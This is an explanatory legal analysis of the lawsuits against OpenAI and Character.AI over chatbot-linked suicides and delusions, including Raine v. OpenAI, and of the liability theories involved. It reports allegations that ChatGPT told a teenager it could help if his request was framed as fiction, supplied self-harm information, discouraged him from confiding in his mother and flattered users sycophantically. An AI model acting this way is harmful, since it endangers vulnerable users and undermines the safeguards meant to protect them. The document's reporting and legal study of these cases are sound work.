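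OpenAI drew the most criticism for arguing that Adam misused ChatGPT. In a passage quoted by Futurism, its lawyers wrote that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to his death, his misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it. The company offered this argument as a fallback in case its denial of causation fails. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accuses Adam of breaking rules that required minors to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, banned using it for suicide or self-harm, and prohibited bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI's lawyers contend that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder.

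According to the complaint, ChatGPT resisted answering one of Adam's questions, then gave him the information after he wrote that he was creating a character. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT had suggested this way around its safeguards by telling him it could help if he was asking for a piece of fiction. OpenAI also allegedly had no system for verifying a user's age or a parent's consent, so its rule on parental permission relied on children choosing to obey it.

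OpenAI accuses the Raines' lawyers of quoting selectively. The company promised to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which it published the day it answered the lawsuit. It also warned that its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health, TechSpot reported. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing".

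ChatGPT's final message to Adam shows that the objection about context has some basis. The quotation in the original complaint stops after ChatGPT tells him that he wants to die because he is tired, not because he is weak. The *Raine v. OpenAI first amended complaint* quotes more of the message, though still with gaps. ChatGPT went on to ask Adam to talk before he did anything final and to say what he was feeling at that moment. The Raines' lawyers cite this as another attempt to prolong the conversation, but a juror might see it as an attempt to stop him.

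### The design features the plaintiffs blame

The first eight suits all blame the same five features of ChatGPT, according to the plaintiffs' petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI chose these features to keep people using the product, and that together the features made some users dependent on it.

One feature at issue is ChatGPT's memory, which saved details from one conversation and drew on them in later ones. OpenAI switched it on by default, and Adam left it on. His parents' lawyers allege that ChatGPT built up a psychological profile of him and used it to seem more understanding than any person could be. They also argue that a product with so much information about Adam should have recognised an emergency, but treated each new question as innocent. Deleting old messages would weaken the illusion of intimacy, but it could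 make the second problem worse by removing the context a chatbot needs to recognise that a user is in danger.

The lawyers also object to ChatGPT's human-like manner. It writes "I understand" and "I'm here for you", and they argue that teenagers, whose social judgment is still developing, have trouble telling such phrases from real care.

OpenAI has conceded more about sycophancy than about any other feature. The lawyers quote its admission that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. The admission is therefore weaker evidence about the version he used than the lawyers imply, although the chats they quote contain a great deal of flattery.

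The plaintiffs also object that ChatGPT often ended its replies with an offer to keep talking, even when the subject was suicide. The Raines' lawyers link these offers to the growth in Adam's use, which eventually passed 650 messages a day, counting both his and ChatGPT's. If their figures are right, his use did grow, but he might have written more anyway as his condition got worse.

The last feature is constant availability. ChatGPT once told Adam that it would always be there, with the "same voice, same stillness". On its own, this seems the least like a defect of the five, since nearly every website is available all night. It matters more in combination with the others, because a service that is always available and nearly always agrees can be easier to turn to than a sleeping parent.

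Besides money, the Raines have asked the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, obtain parental consent, tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and automatically end conversations about self-harm methods. After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced optional parental controls, which the family's lawyers dismissed as superficial.

### Why GPT-4o is the version at issue

Adam talked with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. The first eight suits all concern that model. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Because they focus on one model, the plaintiffs can point to decisions made on specific dates and don't have to argue that chatbots in general are dangerous.

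The *Raine v. OpenAI first amended complaint* makes the most specific of these allegations, about the written rules OpenAI uses to shape ChatGPT's behaviour. In guidelines from 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that." Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with rules that, on mental health, instructed ChatGPT to make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources where appropriate, and not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI published a further revision that left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

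The lawyers argue that OpenAI gave up a clear safeguard to keep users engaged. They note that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

The lawyers somewhat overstate the change. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but it only banned content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Under the 2025 rules, ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Much of what it allegedly wrote to Adam therefore broke both sets of rules. A stronger version of the Raines' argument is that an instruction never to leave the conversation made those breaches more likely. They would need internal evidence from OpenAI to show that the company wrote the instruction to increase use, since it could also have wanted to avoid abandoning people in distress.

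OpenAI's test results are more direct evidence about the model. In August 2025 the company published safety scores for GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. According to the Raines' lawyers, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, which are closer to how Adam used it.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", which is the problem that concerns the CHATBOT Act's sponsors. The Raines' lawyers accept that this happens but call it a distraction from the rule changes. They allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange of a chat. If so, limiting the length of conversations would have prevented only some of the failures they describe.

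### The first eight cases

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had both represented families against Character.AI, filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Eight days later they petitioned to have one judge manage these cases and the Raines' case.

| Person allegedly harmed | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death by suicide |
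| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | Death by suicide |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

Five of the eight cases concerned deaths, and two concerned minors. (The petition, reproduced by the San Francisco Superior Court, contains some slips. It gives two ages for Enneking, and in one place dates the Raines' suit to August 2026 instead of August 2025.)

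Cedric Lacey brought the second case involving a minor, over the death of his son Amaurie. The petition attributes Amaurie's death to "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal thoughts that ChatGPT caused. This wording can't be taken as a diagnosis, because the lawyers used it for all five deaths, including Adam Raine's, and the Raines did not allege in their original complaint that Adam had delusions. Unlike the Raines, Lacey and the families of the three adults who died base a negligence claim on an alleged violation of California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all eight cases.

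The three surviving adults allege that ChatGPT fostered or reinforced false beliefs, and two allege that they also had suicidal thoughts. Sycophancy is central to claims like these because a chatbot can strengthen a false belief by agreeing with it, even if it never mentions self-harm.

### Mathias Habib and the later suits

In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father, Charbel, said this happened through "a few conversations" over three months. He said Mathias was at the top of his class and liked hiking, painting and making films.

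The case differs from the Raines' in ways that could matter at trial. OpenAI can point to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, but Mathias, according to his lawyers, had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That would remove one of the company's main arguments, but it does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since teenagers can hide distress from their families and the police. The alleged conversations are also different. Software that looks for talk of self-harm might not flag a discussion of whether life is worth living, which plenty of healthy 15-year-olds think about. Jurors would need to see who first raised the subject of death and how ChatGPT responded as the conversations grew darker.

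Tech Justice Law announced two cases involving adults alongside the Habib suit. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. Their lawyers said both plaintiffs are recovering.

Other suits filed in 2026 involve delusions and suicide. A *Complaint* (2026) filed in San Francisco in April describes a 53-year-old entrepreneur in a mental-health crisis and alleges that GPT-4o fed his belief that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the suicide of her daughter Alice, who had turned to ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The *Carrier v. OpenAI complaint* (2026) contains the same seven legal claims as the Raines' complaint.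 In July, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Some of the claims do not involve emotional dependence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

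Two of the first eight cases involve minors. The Habib suit brings the number of minors to at least three, but later public counts do not separate children from adults, so the current share is unclear. Most of the people in the first eight suits were adults, so the CHATBOT Act's family accounts and consent rules would not have covered them.

The number of suits is also poor evidence of how often ChatGPT causes harm, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and some firms advertise for clients. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some people who die by suicide will have talked to it beforehand whether or not it affected them. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died. His estimate doesn't separate people ChatGPT harmed, if any, from those it failed to save or never had a chance of saving, though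 the Raines' lawyers treat it as an admission of an epidemic.

### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition and coordinated 12 cases, the original eight and four newer ones, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. This California procedure puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, who can settle shared disputes about evidence and law once. The cases don't have to be tried together, and each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to the person in their case.

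OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of the newer cases, opposed it. Their reasons are not in the order, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the other families in the petition, and coordination meant waiting for those families. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge could take over. The pause stopped new motions about discovery and new challenges to the complaints, although the parties still had to try to resolve existing disagreements over evidence.

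In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death suit, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself. Seeborg found that the case overlapped too little with related state litigation against OpenAI to justify either step, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute.

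By late July, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers predicted at a hearing in San Francisco on 24 July that the number would reach 50 or more. Microsoft had also become a defendant. The judge was just starting to plan the litigation, which could last for years.

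That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in early August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The team has four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. Schulman warned the lawyers to work together without "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. The lawyers in the Habib, Hill and Works cases expect those suits to join the proceeding. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no verdict in any of the suits against OpenAI and no trial date in the coordinated cases.

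## What must the plaintiffs prove?

The families suing OpenAI rely mostly on ordinary injury law, which courts developed for things like cars, drugs and power tools. No court has yet decided how far that law applies to ChatGPT. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

The coordinated cases in San Francisco depend mainly on California law, while Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI depended on Florida's. A wrongful death claim needs some underlying legal fault, and the families allege four main kinds. The table gives California's version of each.

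| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | The company supplied a product; its design was defective; the defect was a substantial factor in the harm | Whether a chatbot is a product; whether a safer design was feasible; causation |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The product carried a substantial risk in foreseeable use; the company knew of it, or could have known from the science of the time; ordinary users would not have recognised it; the company gave no adequate warning; that was a substantial factor in the harm | What the company knew; whether a warning would have changed anything |
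| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care; it failed to take reasonable care; the failure was a substantial factor in the harm | Whether the duty exists; causation |
| Negligence based on a criminal statute | The company broke the law; the breach caused the harm; the law exists to prevent that kind of harm and to protect people like the victim | Whether the company acted deliberately |

A "substantial factor" is something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

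### Design defect

A California jury can find a design defective under either of two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, without expert opinion on the merits of the design.

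The Raines could argue that no parent expects a homework helper to advise a suicidal boy not to confide in his mother. OpenAI could answer that chatbots are too new for the public to have settled expectations of them, and that how a model composes replies is a technical matter. The test seems to suit the worst exchanges better than features such as memory, which many users find helpful. But the more a family relies on ChatGPT's words, the easier it is for OpenAI to call the case an attack on speech.

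Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must first show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been.

Some lawyers doubt that this analysis suits language models. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody can trace a given reply to a specific piece of programming. It quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on how little developers know about why a model chooses one word over another. That makes it hard to show jurors a faulty part. But OpenAI has the burden of proof on this test in California, so some of the uncertainty would count against it. A company can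 also make the design safer without repairing the model, by running separate software that checks conversations and intervenes.

### A worked example: ending the conversation

Suppose a chatbot keeps talking to a user who has repeatedly said he intends to kill himself. His family argues that a safer chatbot would have ended the conversation.

Death is the gravest possible harm, but its likelihood is much harder to establish than its gravity, because the jury needs to know how often continuing such a conversation makes a death more likely.

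Ending a conversation is technically simple, and Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive ones in August 2025. Knowing when to end one is harder. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but missed his last photograph. In Mathias Habib's case there may have been even less to detect. His father told KQED that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter that treated those words as warning signs would also interrupt many harmless conversations about philosophy.

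The financial cost would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the dispute would centre on the harm to other users. Someone in crisis might lose the only conversation they were willing to have. When Anthropic let Claude end conversations, it instructed the models not to do so with people who might be about to hurt themselves or others. Novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives also have good reasons to discuss suicide. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that developers facing broad liability would first restrict some of the information users find most useful.

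These drawbacks make a blanket cut-off a weak alternative for the family to propose. The Raines ask for something narrower, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm *methods*. A chatbot could also refuse dangerous information every time, drop any role-play, stay in the conversation to encourage the user to contact a crisis line, and alert a parent if the user is a minor. Alerts could harm teens who live with the person they are afraid of. Refusing the information burdens other users much less and addresses some of the most serious messages Adam allegedly received, so I expect the family's case to be strongest on refusal.

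California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that bar does not apply to strict liability claims. The Raines could therefore cite the parental controls OpenAI introduced after they sued as evidence that such controls were feasible.

### Failure to warn

A company can lose a failure-to-warn claim even if its design was reasonable. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but parents could not learn from that warning that safeguards may weaken in long conversations or that a child may become dependent on the chatbot. The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew, or could have known, of those risks before the harm occurred. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the long-conversation problem more than four months after Adam died, so internal records from before his death would matter more.

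They must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off Character.AI if she had known of its dangers, and the judge accepted this as enough to proceed. At trial the company could have asked whether she read warnings on other apps. A parent who doesn't know that a child is using a chatbot may never see its warnings, so the plaintiffs would do better to show that the company could have reached parents directly.

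### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the jury judges the company's conduct, so the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week is more directly relevant than it is in strict liability. But a court must first find that the company owed the user a duty of care.

California law requires everyone to use reasonable care, but it does not generally require people to prevent someone else's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor. The Raines can reply that they accuse ChatGPT of making Adam's situation worse, not of failing to rescue him. Cynthia Montoya would have had more trouble making this argument, because her daughter's chatbot, Hero, had mostly offered sympathy.

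Plaintiffs with purely psychological injuries may face another obstacle outside California. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case, a federal court held that product liability under New York law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A similar rule would make it hard for someone to sue over delusions alone.

### Aiding suicide

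California Penal Code § 401(a) makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Four of the first five families with a death in the coordinated cases base a negligence claim on it. They do not need a criminal conviction. If they prove a breach on the balance of probabilities, along with the other elements in the table, the court presumes that OpenAI was negligent unless the company rebuts the presumption.

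This looks like the hardest of the four claims to prove, because the statute requires the defendant to have acted "deliberately". In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son listened to Osbourne's music and killed himself. The California Court of Appeal held that the statute requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide, and dismissed the case. ChatGPT's conduct fits that test better than a record does, since it allegedly answered one particular boy who had described his plans. But software cannot commit a felony, so the families must prove a deliberate act by OpenAI or its staff, and nobody there is alleged to have known who Adam was. Evidence that the company knew ChatGPT sometimes encouraged suicide and left it running would support recklessness, but would not obviously prove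 a deliberate wish to help anyone die.

### When a suicide breaks the causal chain

A company at fault is still not liable if the death would have happened anyway. If its fault did contribute, a court must also decide whether the person's decision to die was a new cause that relieves the company of responsibility.

Courts traditionally did not hold defendants liable for another person's suicide, because they saw suicide as a voluntary act. California's leading case, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), makes exceptions. A negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not understand the act or could not resist the impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, the plaintiff need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals and jails can also be liable, because they have custody of people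 whose suicides they can foresee and have a duty to prevent.

The families will probably argue that a suicide is foreseeable, and so does not break the chain of causation, when the user has been discussing it with the chatbot for months. That argument is strong for Adam's last weeks, after he had reported several attempts, but weaker for Mathias, who allegedly talked about philosophy and had no known history of mental illness. Foreseeability may not be enough in either case, because OpenAI had no custody of its users and the person's mental state also matters under *Tate*. Adam's lawyers might have to show that ChatGPT helped produce an impulse he could not resist, and his careful planning could count against that.

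Prior illness makes a suicide easier to foresee, but it also gives the company another explanation for the death. California law lets an unusually vulnerable person recover damages for harm that a healthier person would have escaped. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not automatically defeat the claim, but his parents must still show that ChatGPT helped cause his death.

ChatGPT's advice to seek help is evidence on the same question. A jury could see the referrals as reasonable care by OpenAI, and find that Adam chose to ignore them, or as proof that OpenAI's product had detected the danger. A referral that ended the discussion would help OpenAI far more than one immediately followed by the information he had asked for.

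The plaintiffs in the Florida State University suit must prove a longer chain of causation, because another person killed the victims. OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it, according to Law360.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

In a ruling on the motions to dismiss dated 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including strict liability, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell rather than his mother.

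On negligence, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty because, by releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She rejected the idea that Character Technologies had custody over Sewell as a hospital does over a patient. She also let Garcia pursue Google, both as the maker of a product component and for aiding and abetting.

She treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She cited alleged defects such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. But she also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those defects. Her distinction is hard to apply because a plaintiff can blame almost any harmful reply on a missing safeguard.

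Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but said it had not shown that its chatbot's output was speech. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that it was. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. Conway drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI tool.

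The order therefore does not hold that chatbot output lacks protection, though people often describe it that way. It does not mention Section 230, decide whether Sewell's suicide broke the causal chain, or find that the app was defective. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the court refused in July 2025. The January settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review the order.

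Critics of the ruling think it may not last. The free-speech group FIRE calls its First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". The label matters because strict liability applies to products. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law rejected a product liability claim from two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court contrasted the guide's ideas with technical tools such as aeronautical charts, and suggested that faulty software might be a product.

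Accepting OpenAI's label would not necessarily defeat the families' claims, although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it would be "dispositive". In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against their owners go ahead. If the judge in the OpenAI cases did the same, the families would lose strict liability and the helpful burden of proof that comes with it, but they could still win. They might have to rewrite some claims, as in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), where Kuhl made the plaintiffs plead their negligent failure-to-warn claim again once it no longer depended on a product.

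### Section 230

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider. That wording supports Garcia's lawyers' argument that a company provides whatever its own model writes, and it makes a Section 230 defence difficult for OpenAI.

The other side can argue that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to whatever the user types. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, warns that leaving generative AI outside the 1996 law could hold back innovation and deprive consumers of useful tools. In the Florida State case, the plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT communicates actively with its users and is not a "passive repository", according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

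The few related rulings favour the plaintiffs. In *Bouck*, a case against a social media platform, a judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the platform's AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling binds no other court and came before any findings of fact. Techdirt reports that a Munich court has held that Google's AI-written search summaries are Google's own content, though German law has no bearing on Section 230. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), no company had raised Section 230 in the chatbot cases as of October 2025.

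The Section 230 defence has also become less useful for avoiding a trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects this defence. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will now have to fight long, expensive lawsuits before they can get them dismissed. The decision governs federal courts, so it would apply to the murder-suicide case before Judge Seeborg but not to the coordinated state cases.

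### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment may protect OpenAI better than Section 230 does. Courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed books, films, games or songs for a death. In *McCollum*, the court held that the First Amendment protected Osbourne's lyrics. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that Character Technologies relied on such cases, including some over suicides by minors.

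*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons for extending First Amendment protection to chatbots. Users have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot's output is instead "purely a process of statistical correlation" and conveys no person's thoughts. I find Bergman's position less convincing because, if chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it, and users would have no constitutional complaint.

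Winning that argument might not win OpenAI the case, because some speech can still lead to liability. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted of words. The case involved a nurse who sought out suicidal people online and urged them to die. Massachusetts' highest court went further in 2019 and upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. By the Minnesota court's reasoning, information about methods given to a person who has announced a plan would be among the easiest output to punish, while a discussion of whether life is suffering, like the one alleged in the Habib case, would be among the hardest.

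Later rulings on chatbot output have mostly avoided the constitutional question. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she applied ordinary defamation law and left what she called "novel issues" for later. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) expects the question to return and thinks many outputs qualify for protection.

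### Breaking the terms of use

OpenAI's warnings to users have already helped it win one lawsuit. When the radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements ChatGPT had made about him, OpenAI cited terms that described the chatbot as not fully reliable (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. It found that because of the disclaimers, no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact (Quinn Emanuel, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026).

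A disclaimer is a weaker defence in an injury case. It can change how a reader understands a false statement, but it does not make encouragement to die less dangerous. Under California law, misuse is a complete defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a teenager ignoring a rule about parental permission is easy to foresee. Minors can also cancel most contracts they make. Garcia disavowed any agreement Sewell had made, although Conway did not have to decide whether it limited her injury claims.

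The argument could still reduce what OpenAI pays. Even in strict liability cases, California juries can divide responsibility between the parties and reduce the damages accordingly. A jury might hold a user partly responsible for deliberately getting around the safeguards, though it would judge a 16-year-old by the standard for someone his age.

### The social media verdicts

The closest thing to a jury test of these theories was the first social media addiction trial, in 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., said the platforms' design had addicted her as a child and caused anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

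Kuhl, who oversaw the case, had decided that the companies were not liable for publishing what other users wrote but could be liable for design features such as endless scrolling. In November 2025 she wrote that companies do not escape liability for a feature just because it led a user to harmful content, Claims Journal reported. After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. On 9 June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported.

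A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the extent of the mental health harms its apps caused. This was closer to a failure-to-warn case than to one about addictive design. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to the state's children (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). Meta then settled with a group of state attorneys general in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

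The verdicts should encourage the chatbot plaintiffs, mainly because jurors accepted that software design could damage a young person's mental health. But Kuhl separated design from content largely because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's replies, so the families have less need to keep those words out of their case. For the same reason, OpenAI can more naturally claim First Amendment protection for them than Meta could for a scrolling feed.

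Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot. Meta could remove endless scrolling without changing any posts, but OpenAI can't make ChatGPT less sycophantic without changing what it writes. Notifications, memory and age checks are easier to treat as design alone, but they are not what the Raines find most disturbing in Adam's chats. To help prove causation, K.G.M. could tell jurors what the platforms had done to her. Adam died and cannot testify, but his parents have a record of nearly everything he and ChatGPT wrote to each other.

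## What have governments alleged against the companies?

State attorneys general have sued the same companies under consumer-protection law, which does not require them to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, the hardest part of the families' cases. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and ten other states have since sued OpenAI. Only Kentucky sued before the senators introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April, so its suit is the only one that could have influenced the bill as introduced.

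The table compares the timing of the main government actions with that date. Lawyers at O'Melveny, who advise companies, listed the earlier letters in *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

| Date | Action | Type | Before or after the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 54 attorneys general urge Congress to study AI and child exploitation | Letter | Before |
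| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about sexualised chats with minors | Warning letter | Before |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission asks how chatbots affect children | Inquiry | Before |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies | Warning letter | Before |
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character Technologies | Lawsuit | Before |
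| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | After |
| Summer 2026 | Federal Trade Commission begins investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation | After |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Lawsuits | After |
| 23 October 2026 | Texas sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | After |

### How a consumer-protection suit works

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can enforce that law without waiting for an injured person to sue. Kentucky's law bans "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade.

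To prove deception, a state usually has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It doesn't have to prove that the company's product caused anyone's illness or death. Suppose a company tells parents that its app is suitable for 13-year-olds while its own records show that the app often sends sexual messages to children that age. The company has misled every parent who relied on that assurance, including those whose children never received such a message.

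An unfairness claim is closer to what the families allege. A state typically has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh, but it can rely on harm to consumers in general. Kentucky has a stricter standard and treats "unfair" as meaning unconscionable.

The forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson told the psychiatrist Frances (2026), in an interview for *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, that he expected individual plaintiffs to struggle to link a chatbot to a mental illness, because there is little robust research and the company can argue that heavy use was a symptom of the illness. A state avoids most of that argument, but it still has to prove that the chatbot was less safe than the company claimed. To do that, it needs much the same chat logs and internal tests as the families do.

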